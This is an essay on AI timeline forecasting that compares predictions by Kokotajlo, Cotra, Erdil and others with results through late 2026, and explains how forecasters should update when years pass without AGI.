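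Both sides expect slow adoption until 2029, so seeing it should hardly change a reader's opinion. Very fast adoption would be more of a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan, because limits on the speed of adoption are central to their view. But it wouldn't show that AI could soon do all of AI research, so it would only partly support *AI 2027*.

Revenue matters more as evidence on Erdil's view than on Kokotajlo's, because Erdil expects broad automation to come before any dramatic acceleration. If revenue growth stalled, Erdil should lengthen his timeline, while Kokotajlo could say that the important work was happening inside the companies. Even Erdil's slow forecast was fast by economists' standards. He guessed that AI would make output in 2030 about 5% higher than it would otherwise have been, and he recalled a well-known estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu of only 0.5% or 0.6% over ten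 years. Growth figures for the next few years could therefore distinguish Erdil's view from Acemoglu's much better than from Kokotajlo's.

### Which observations had occurred by late 2026

| Observation | Whose view it would change | Main weakness as a test | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI within a decade | Kapoor and Narayanan | Comes too late | No |
| Recursive self-improvement | Kapoor and Narayanan | Hard to say when it begins | Not in full |
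| Skills transfer from games and simulations to real tasks | Narayanan | Training data is secret | Unclear |
| An agent that is reliable at any price | Narayanan | Nobody gave probabilities | Not clearly |
| A general assistant worth using, in 2025 or 2026 | Narayanan | Absence is weak evidence | Unclear |
| AIs hold broad authority inside AI companies | Narayanan | Outsiders see little of it | Partly |
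| A rapid trend in agency | Erdil | He has to trust the benchmark | Largely |
| Competence at unfamiliar games | Erdil | Developers can train for the format | Largely |
| Revenue grows without slowing | Erdil | Mixes capability with adoption | Mostly |

Erdil's tests have progressed the most. METR's time horizons for AI agents were doubling every few months in early 2026, and by November models had learned to play most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Those games require at least as much practical reasoning as the password puzzles, so Barnett was probably right about the puzzles too. By then, OpenAI's annual revenue was about four times the $12 billion Erdil had expected for 2025, although it had hardly changed in two months. Erdil has moved his median by about five years, which seems modest given that he said in 2025 he was mainly waiting for evidence of agency.

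The joint statement's forecast about benchmarks is also coming true early, but both sides had thought this possible. All five authors also expected that even in early 2029 AIs would not be able to discover new science on their own. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt, seem to contradict this if mathematics counts as science. The *AI 2027* team had barely agreed with the forecasts for 2029, so the miss should count more against Kapoor and Narayanan.

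They could answer that a proof is easier to check than most research. Their experiments since the statement have focused on this difference. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, reports one in which an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's store. The agent made two mistakes, and a person had to fix one of them. This is close to the reliable agent Cotra described, but one job can't establish reliability.

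*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for running experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and firmly rejected both.

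The agents had sensible ideas but tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats. A second model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The result also fits both views. A reader of the joint statement had asked about a future in which AI does 60% to 70% of AI research tasks while people supply the creative ideas, and these experiments closely resemble that. But the two sides had already agreed that, before strong AGI, the parts of research that AI couldn't do would slow down the rest. Either paper would have been much stronger evidence for *AI 2027* if it had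 been good enough to accept. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since released better models.

A dispute over the *AI 2027* scorecard shows the same difficulty. The scorecard estimated in 2026 that events were running at 65% of the scenario's pace. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The scorecard put AI companies' revenue at 80% of the prediction, but AI's speed-up of research at only 17%. METR's November estimate of that speed-up has probably made the 17% figure out of date.

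Cotra's view from inside the companies is now partly available. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes that the leading companies are close to having AI carry out all the execution work in AI research, such as writing code and preparing training data. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code it adds to its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour.

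These figures show AIs doing most of the work, but Narayanan had agreed to change his views if AIs also ran teams and controlled money. AI has not fully achieved recursive self-improvement either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledged in 2026 that "we are not there yet".

Narayanan hadn't changed his position by July 2026. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) maintained that his framework is correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity, and explained why he wasn't worried about recursive self-improvement. To make his claim about the framework testable, he would have to specify how large a jump, over how many months, would count as a discontinuity.

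## Whether near-term forecasts sort people by their long-term views

Christiano, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the people they argued with mostly knew each other and read the same papers, so the similarity of their forecasts for the next few years might not extend beyond their small circle. Tournaments and surveys of hundreds of people partly show the same pattern. People who expect more of AI in the long run also tend to expect more of it next year, but they and the people who expect less have often been wrong by a wide margin in the same direction.

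### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. They revised their forecasts over four stages while arguing in teams, and could win prizes for good explanations. Some of the 172 questions closed within about three years, and others ran to 2100.

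The superforecasters and experts disagreed about most subjects, and about AI most of all. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060 and the median AI expert in 2046. The term meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined judges, answer expert questions, solve interview-level coding problems and quickly learn a hard Atari game, a lower bar than AGI.

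By mid-2025, 38 questions had closed. The first four rows of the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* and show the probabilities each group gave to what happened. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages. The questions in the last four rows are still open, and the AGI questions depend on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists.

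| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Bits for the experts if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 |
| AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% | 3.2 |
| AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 1.2 |
| AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 0.2 |
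| World output grows by over 15% in a year by 2100 | 2.75% | 25% | 3.2 |

The superforecasters gave the four results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups badly underestimated AI, though the experts did so less. If the four questions were independent, they would provide six bits of evidence for the experts, but better language models produced all four results, so one or two bits is more realistic.

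That is still more than I would expect if near-term forecasts contained no trace of long-term views.

The experts' probabilities for the benchmark and Olympiad results were 2.2 to 3.7 times the superforecasters', and their probability for AGI by 2050 was also about 2.2 times as high.

Results that surprise everybody exaggerate such gaps. Suppose both groups' forecasts were bell curves of the same width. The result would be 1.3 standard deviations above the centre for the group that gave it a 9.7% chance, and 0.7 above for the group that gave it a 24.6% chance. The centres would then be only 0.6 standard deviations apart, which most people would call broad agreement.

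Agreement is clearer when the participants are grouped by how much they worried about AI rather than by profession. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the full report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the most and least worried forecasters. Karger and colleagues likewise found that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future.

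They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result that could embarrass them is due soon. That may be right, but the same pattern could appear if people honestly extended the same trend for three years and disagreed about what happens after that.

### Accuracy and long-term beliefs

The Forecasting Research Institute also split participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions, and found that the correlations between accuracy and estimates of risk in 2100 were all close to zero. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall.

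This overall score hides the experts' advantage on AI, because it also covers climate technology, nuclear weapons and biology. AI experts did better than superforecasters because they expected faster progress. Experts in climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but this made them less accurate, because progress was slower than either group expected. For example, the median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster thought $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

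Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. If rules that use no forecast for 2100 do as well as the participants, the participants' scores are unlikely to show much about whose views about 2100 are more accurate.

### A standing panel of experts

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed its members regularly since 2025. Its median forecasts for AGI, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, are among the latest. In April and May 2026, it asked members to forecast METR's time horizon on software tasks at 80% reliability instead of 50%. The best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

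| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median date for 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The public's forecast for December was half an hour below the superforecasters', but its date for eight-hour tasks was nine years later. The public's medians imply that the horizon would double in eight months and then take about ten years to grow by a factor of 2.7. Some respondents may not have compared their two answers. Someone who looked only at the one-year forecasts would still have missed nearly all of the disagreement.

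The Forecasting Research Institute notes that, before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had almost reached the experts' year-end forecast by early May.

The panel is weaker evidence about how people with early and late AGI dates differ, because the experts' and superforecasters' median AGI dates are only three years apart. Individual experts disagree widely about the speed of progress, according to a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. To test whether long-term views show up in short-term forecasts, the institute would have to compare the one-year forecasts of experts who expect AGI early with those of experts who expect it late.

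The AGI question is also unusual because panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. A late date could therefore partly reflect doubts about whether their colleagues would agree. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its account of an earlier question of this type after readers objected to the reporting, according to comments on its announcement of the panel.

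### A survey that did split people by date

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 there would be machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040.

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
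|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

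Epoch AI found that people who expected such machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. It charts the gap for FrontierMath but doesn't quantify it. The early group's average accuracy score on the benchmark questions was −0.014 and the late group's was +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference this large about 39% of the time.

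The groups could have made different forecasts and still been equally accurate. Suppose the early group had forecast 46% on FrontierMath and the late group 36%. The result was 40.7%, so both would have been off by about five points and scored almost the same, despite disagreeing by ten points. This could easily have happened, since the overall median was so close to the result.

Forecasts also depended on when people answered. OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Before the announcement, the median forecast was about 30 points below the eventual result; afterwards, it was about 10 points above. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) found that later answers were generally more optimistic on other benchmarks too. A fair comparison of forecasters who expect AGI early with those who expect it late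 would have to separate answers given before and after the announcement.

Revenue surprised nearly everyone, and only 58% of respondents' 80% confidence ranges included the true figure. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but revenue also grew almost fivefold in a year, while many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

### One forecaster's predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey, although she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath and expected revenue of only $17 billion. In January 2026 she published new predictions on her blog, including five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones she put at about 20%. She reviewed them there in August (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

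| Field | 80% task | By 13 August | 20% task | By 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Yes | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | No |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | No |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film fit for a festival | Not yet |
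| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | No |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Yes | Write a paper good enough for a top journal or conference | "In spirit" |

Cotra used two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help with the scoring. Fable rated it likely that an AI had organised a birthday party without anybody documenting it, and Sol rated it unlikely. The mathematics paper was also hard to judge. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper.

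Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of December. At a steady pace, it would have completed three by the time of the review, about 60% of the way through the period. It had completed four, counting the visual novel and the paper. That is a third more than expected, roughly in line with her own estimate that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

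This measures how well Cotra predicted 2026, but to compare her view with another we need someone else's probabilities. A hypothetical sceptic might have given Pokémon and the Olympiad problem 50% each and the paper 5%. If the paper counts and the questions are independent, the three results favour Cotra over the sceptic by 3.4 bits. An enthusiast who gave them 95%, 95% and 50% would beat Cotra by 1.8 bits. The sceptic and the enthusiast could each have expected AGI at almost any date.

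In January, Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance that a single AI would outperform the top human expert in every field. She didn't think the early successes should automatically raise these figures, partly because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. Her caution is sensible, but if success on the ten tasks would barely have raised her longer-term forecasts, failure should barely have lowered them, so the tasks were a weak test of her timeline.

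### What a missing correlation can show

The tournament's near-zero correlations rule out a strong link between short-run accuracy and long-term beliefs, so nobody can use those 38 questions to claim that the best forecasters share their views about 2100. A weaker link could still exist, because luck has a large effect on scores based on so few questions.

Suppose a tenth of the variation in accuracy scores came from lasting skill and the rest from luck, and that the true correlation between skill and some long-term belief was 0.4. Luck would shrink the observed correlation to 0.4 × √0.1, or about 0.13. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 before researchers can confidently distinguish it from zero, so they would probably miss a fairly substantial relationship.

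Long-term beliefs are also hard to measure. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 and almost 75% by 2100. Hadshar reports that in a later survey the median was only 13% for AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or have an equally large effect on the economy. The definitions differ, but the same survey also produced a 3% chance of 15% growth by 2100 and a 3.8% chance of it by 2070, which can't both be right because growth by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100. If people's answers about the distant future change this much with the wording, even a perfect measure of short-run accuracy would correlate with them only weakly.

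The AI Digest survey had a different limitation, in that few people with timelines as long as Erdil's took part. Since 90% of its respondents expected machines better than people at everything by 2040, most of the "late" group expected this only a few years later than the "early" group. Comparing people who expect it in 2028 with people who expect it in 2035 can't show much about a dispute between 2030 and 2060.

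Comparing the two groups is even harder when a result surprises both. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast, so most respondents had underestimated it, but this favoured the early group only to the extent that it had thought such revenue likelier than the late group did. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). Publishing each respondent's full probabilities alongside their AGI date would let readers calculate how much likelier one group had thought a result than the other.

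## How far a year without AGI shifts a forecast

Every year so far has ended without AGI. Forecasters who expected AGI early thought this less likely than those who expected it late, so each such year is evidence for the later view. This evidence doesn't require a benchmark or a judge. But one year without AGI is very weak evidence, and other news from the same year can easily outweigh it.

### Deleting the year that has passed

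Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving this year, 40% in the four years after that, and 50% later still. If the year ends without AGI, the forecaster drops the 10% and divides the other two numbers by 0.9 so they add up to 100%. The chance for the next four years rises from 40% to about 44%, and the chance for the later period rises from 50% to about 56%. AGI is still 1.25 times as likely to arrive in the later period as in the next four years, because the year without AGI ruled out only an arrival in that year.

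If a forecaster gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving this year and it doesn't arrive, their median moves to the date that used to be their 55th percentile. In general, the median moves up the old forecast by half the probability that the year ruled out. The more thinly the forecaster had spread probability just after the old median, the more months this shift covers.

The simplest forecast gives AGI the same chance every year until it arrives. If the median is four years away, that chance is 15.9% a year. After a year without AGI, the median is still four years away, so the median date has moved back by a full year.

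Most forecasters think some work remains, so they consider AGI less likely next month than in a typical month a few years from now. A lognormal distribution, a bell curve in the logarithm of the waiting time, has this shape and also a long tail of late dates. Its log standard deviation measures its spread. With a median of 4 years and a log standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 1.5 and 11 years.

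| Shape of the forecast | Median wait | Chance of AGI in the first year | Median date moves back by | Median wait a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance every year | 4 years | 15.9% | 1 year | 4 years |
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 0.5 | 4 years | 0.3% | 3 days | 3 years |
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 1 | 4 years | 8.3% | 0.44 years | 3.4 years |
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 1.5 | 4 years | 17.8% | 1.6 years | 4.6 years |
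| Same chance every year | 40 years | 1.7% | 1 year | 40 years |
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 1 | 40 years | 0.01% | 2 days | 39 years |

A forecaster with the last of these curves hardly reacts to a year without AGI, having given AGI only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of arriving that year. The forecaster in the fourth row thought AGI might well be very close or very far away, and the year ruled out much of the first possibility. To that forecaster, AGI now looks further away than it did a year ago, even though the original forecast wasn't a mistake.

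Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, as Forethought describes it, gave AGI about a 10% chance of arriving within a year and a 35% chance of arriving during the four-year presidential term that starts in 2029, which contains his median. That is nearly 9 percentage points a year during the term. If a year passed without AGI and nothing else changed, his median would move later by 5 percentage points of the original probability, half of the 10% ruled out, which is a shift of roughly seven months.

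### Bits per year

A forecaster with a constant yearly chance and a median of *m* years gives a year without AGI a probability of 2^(−1/*m*). If two such forecasters have medians *m*₁ and *m*₂, and *m*₁ is the shorter, the likelihood ratio for the year is 2^(−1/*m*₂) ÷ 2^(−1/*m*₁). Taking the base-2 logarithm gives

bits per year toward the later view = 1/*m*₁ − 1/*m*₂

The table applies this to the medians of 4, 13 and 40 years that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023.

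| Medians compared | Bits per year | Years needed for one bit | Years needed for odds of 10 to 1, starting from even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 40 years | 0.225 | 4.4 | 15 |
| 4 and 13 years | 0.173 | 5.8 | 19 |
| 13 and 40 years | 0.052 | 19 | 64 |

A reader who gave the 4-year view a 25% chance against the 40-year view would lower it to 22% after one year without AGI. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the 40-year view takes far longer than the four years in which AGI has an even chance of arriving under the 4-year view. The odds also shift slowly when the yearly chance of AGI isn't constant. With lognormal curves of log standard deviation 1, the first year provides only 0.12 bits of evidence and the third provides 0.3, but the odds still take about 16 years to reach 10 to 1.

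The 13-year and 40-year views are even harder to tell apart by waiting. Under both, a single year without AGI had a probability of about 95% or more, so even after two decades without AGI, a reader who started out equally confident in both would be only twice as confident in the 40-year view as in the 13-year view.

### Arrival is stronger evidence than absence

Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50% in 2023, and Erdil put it at 6%. If AGI arrived by then, the likelihood ratio would be 50 to 6, or about 3.1 bits in favour of Kokotajlo's forecast. If it didn't, the ratio would be 94 to 50, or about 0.9 bits in favour of Erdil's. A reader who started with 25% on Kokotajlo's forecast would move up to 74% if AGI arrived and down to 15% if it didn't.

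This asymmetry is fair to both forecasters, since Erdil can expect a small gain nearly every time and Kokotajlo a large one about half the time. But readers get only weak evidence before AGI arrives, and the strong evidence comes with AGI itself, when it is too late to prepare.

The absence of AGI is also hard to score if the forecaster never gave a probability. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected this to be clearly falsified by mid-2027, but found Anthropic's confidence unclear because only some of its statements suggest a probability above 50%. A miss would give a sceptic who put the chance at 5% 1.2 bits of evidence over Anthropic if Anthropic meant 60%, but only 0.25 bits if it meant 20%.

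Redwood instead expected that by early 2027 AI would perhaps make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast, and would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. METR's estimate that Anthropic's overall progress had doubled in speed by November 2026 suggests that AI has moved at least that fast. Anthropic could therefore miss its date in a year when AI also exceeded the expectations of Redwood, which thought the date too early.

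### What else happened in the year

The absence of AGI is one observation among many, and a reader should add up the bits of evidence from all of them. A year without AGI provides only 0.225 bits against a 4-year median. Any other result would roughly cancel that if the short view had given it a 35% chance and the long view 30%.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that METR's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a 20% chance to anything below about 15 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called that forecast much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already more than doubled the previous record of about five hours. METR's 95% range for the new model was 5.3 to 66 hours. For a forecaster who assumes a constant chance of AGI per year, those seven weeks without AGI could have moved the forecast date only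 seven weeks later, and the new model was a good reason to move it earlier by more than that.

A year's results can also make early dates less likely without making late ones more likely. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lowered his chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. He had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible, but it hadn't happened, so most of the ways automation could still arrive that early required a breakthrough that pushed progress above the trend. He also saw a reasonable case for raising his chance of automation by 2033, since another year of steady growth in time horizons made the trend more trustworthy, but he didn't think this outweighed the evidence against early dates.

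Someone who fully applied the second argument would end up with a narrower probability curve. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecast for automated coding. The project replied that uncertainty should fall on average but could easily rise. If AGI came to look further away, the probability would spread over more years, during which computing power and the number of researchers would grow more slowly.

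### How the *AI 2027* authors changed their dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland have kept an unusually full record of their revisions, so we can estimate how much their forecasts changed because time passed. The table combines AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* with the group's later updates. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

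| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Starting point |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland corrected errors in their model and saw evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress was slower than in the scenario, and a new model gave later dates |
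| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | They finished the new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Coding agents improved faster than they expected |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | They added new ways to forecast automated coding |
| November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 across the team | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 across the team | METR reported on Anthropic's speed |

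While the team was writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. They kept the 2027 date because he still thought it the single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had later medians, and the post suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

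Several newspapers then reported the January 2026 forecasts as a retreat from 2027. They compared the earlier most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated the change. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had already added a note to *AI 2027* in November to prevent this misunderstanding.

Even when measured properly, Kokotajlo's median moved back by about two and a half years in the nine months to January 2026. Nine months without AGI would account for nine months of that shift if the yearly chance of AGI were constant, and for less than four months if the forecast followed a lognormal curve with a log standard deviation of 1. The rest came from what he had seen and from changes in how he and his colleagues reasoned.

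The second of these had a large effect. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the model the forecasters published that December put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model, largely because they now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. They could have made this change at any time. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* described a smaller example, in which personal medians had moved after more careful thought, and admitted that the views "aren't that stable on reflection".

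The direction reversed in the first quarter of 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier, although another three months had passed without AGI. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut the time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. The group gave some weight to the revenue of Anthropic's coding agent, which had passed $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release.

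Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) could also compare events with their own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they estimated that events were moving at 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. A forecaster who tracks pace this way can learn that a date was too early well before it passes.

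Small changes in such estimates can move a forecast by months. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that coding would be fully automated at about 20 times normal speed. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported surveys of Anthropic's employees that suggested a doubling time closer to 3.5 months. At that rate, it would take 15 months. This six-week difference in doubling time moves the date by about six months, nearly as far as a year without AGI would have moved his median.

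In November, Lifland and colleagues updated their model as a forecaster does when a year passes, by discarding the simulated futures that didn't match what had happened. They kept only those in which AI had already sped up progress about 1.7-fold. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027, or somewhat later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May. Kokotajlo had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 less than three months before this update.

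A year without AGI had eliminated perhaps a tenth of Kokotajlo's probability, while the same operation with the November estimate eliminated nearly all the futures in the model. The new dates therefore depend heavily on whether METR's estimate is right and whether the model was sound enough to filter, since the forecasters are still trying to explain why the model gave such a speed-up so low a probability.

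### Ord's argument for a broad curve

Ord thinks most people should stop trying to decide whether short or long timelines are correct. Well-informed people still disagree after years of argument, and anyone who adopts a narrow range of dates has to assume that those who disagree are very unlikely to see things more clearly. Many of those experts also spread their probability over a wide range of dates. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median for it is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

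One suggestion is that a reader could reasonably average the three 2023 curves from Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. If we simplify each to a constant yearly chance and weight them equally, the combined median is 11.5 years away. After a year without AGI it is 12.3 years away, so the median date has moved more than 1.8 years later. Kokotajlo's forecast, which has a 4-year median, has lost some weight to the other two, which have much longer medians. But the weights change slowly. Even after ten years without AGI, Kokotajlo's forecast would keep 11% of the weight, down from 33%.

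A broad probability distribution therefore does little to stop a forecaster's median from moving later as years pass without AGI, and can even make it move faster. It does protect the forecaster from being badly surprised. Ord worries about people who name a single year, because most listeners think they can start complaining once that year arrives and nothing has happened. He expects many to dismiss everyone associated with *AI 2027* if 2027 passes uneventfully.

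Some of the disagreement with Ord is about how to act on a broad forecast. People who accept one can still reasonably concentrate on early dates, because early AGI would leave less time to prepare, plans for the near future are easier to make, and much of the work would still be useful if AGI came late. Ord agrees that governments should guard more against early arrival, but he thinks people who already work on AI may be neglecting slower projects. For example, a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving sooner.

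Another objection is that expert disagreement shouldn't settle the matter for someone who has examined the arguments and found one side's much better. That seems right for the few people who have done so, but Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their forecasts widely within a year, which suggests that even those few should be modest about their conclusions. Mowshowitz, who thinks it is clearly a mistake to treat the chance of superintelligence in 2027 as negligible, comes close to Ord on planning. He rejects plans that need more time than 2027 allows, and also plans that fail if the crucial events don't happen in 2027.

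### Is AGI always a few years away?

Critics complain that people with short timelines keep moving the date, so that AGI stays a few years away and nobody has to admit a mistake. Kokotajlo's record partly fits this complaint. At the end of 2022, his median forecast was 2027, about four and a half years away. In January 2026, it was December 2030, almost five years away.

But the median of a lognormal curve that started at the first of those medians, with a log standard deviation of 1, would have moved to about the start of 2030 by January 2026, purely because AGI hadn't arrived. Consistent updating would therefore produce about two and a half of the three and a half years by which his date slipped. His timing is open to criticism, since he kept 2027 until January 2025, by which time the same curve's median would have moved by more than a year. Either he saw enough evidence for early AGI to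 cancel that shift, or he was slow to update.

Over a longer period, his record doesn't fit the complaint. In 2018 his median was around 2070. In late 2020 he gave even odds that the "point of no return", which isn't quite the same event as AGI, would come by 2030. His dates have stayed within a few years of 2030 ever since, so the wait has shrunk from about ten years to a few.

Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred, which weakens the complaint. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly company leaders. Anyone who assumed that what these leaders promised in six months would take 6 to 18 months would have done well. For a six-month forecast, that error is at most a year, but the same threefold delay would turn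 a leader's two-year forecast into six years.

A receding median is consistent when the forecaster's own probability curve implies the movement, or when specific evidence accounts for any movement beyond that. A forecaster who expects the date to recede should not move it later in advance, because the chance of AGI arriving first balances the expected delay. With a constant yearly chance and a four-year median, the probability of AGI by the end of the fourth year starts at 50%. It falls to 40.5% if the first year passes without AGI, and rises to 100% if AGI arrives that year. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, these two probabilities average exactly 50%.

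Moving the date doesn't cancel the accumulated evidence. Someone who says every year that the median time to AGI is four years, with a constant yearly chance, should see an 18% chance of ten years passing without it and a 3% chance of twenty. With a one-year median, the chance of ten years without AGI would be one in a thousand. Elon Musk predicted almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. If he thought each prediction more likely than not, he should have concluded by the third or fourth miss that something was wrong with his method.

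Repeated revisions in one direction are another warning sign, unless the passing of time explains them, because a forecaster who can predict the next revision should make it now. By this test, dates that keep moving earlier are more suspicious than dates that keep moving later, since each year without AGI should push a forecast slightly later. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 by April 2025. He had started with a late date partly because he thought people who worry about AI were likely to be biased towards early ones.

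Mowshowitz makes the same criticism of the forecasters who moved their dates sharply in November 2026. He agrees with the direction of the change, though he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both already described how fast they were moving, so he asks what the forecasters had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. He thinks many of them should have made a large part of the change months earlier.

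## AI research automation as the first separating observation

The forecasters who brought their AGI dates forward in November 2026 were reacting to an estimate of how fast one company was improving its AI. Most earlier news, such as benchmark scores and gold medals, was consistent with both early and late AGI. The automation of AI research could separate the two groups, because most forecasts of early AGI depend on it happening soon, while many people who expect AGI late think it will stall.

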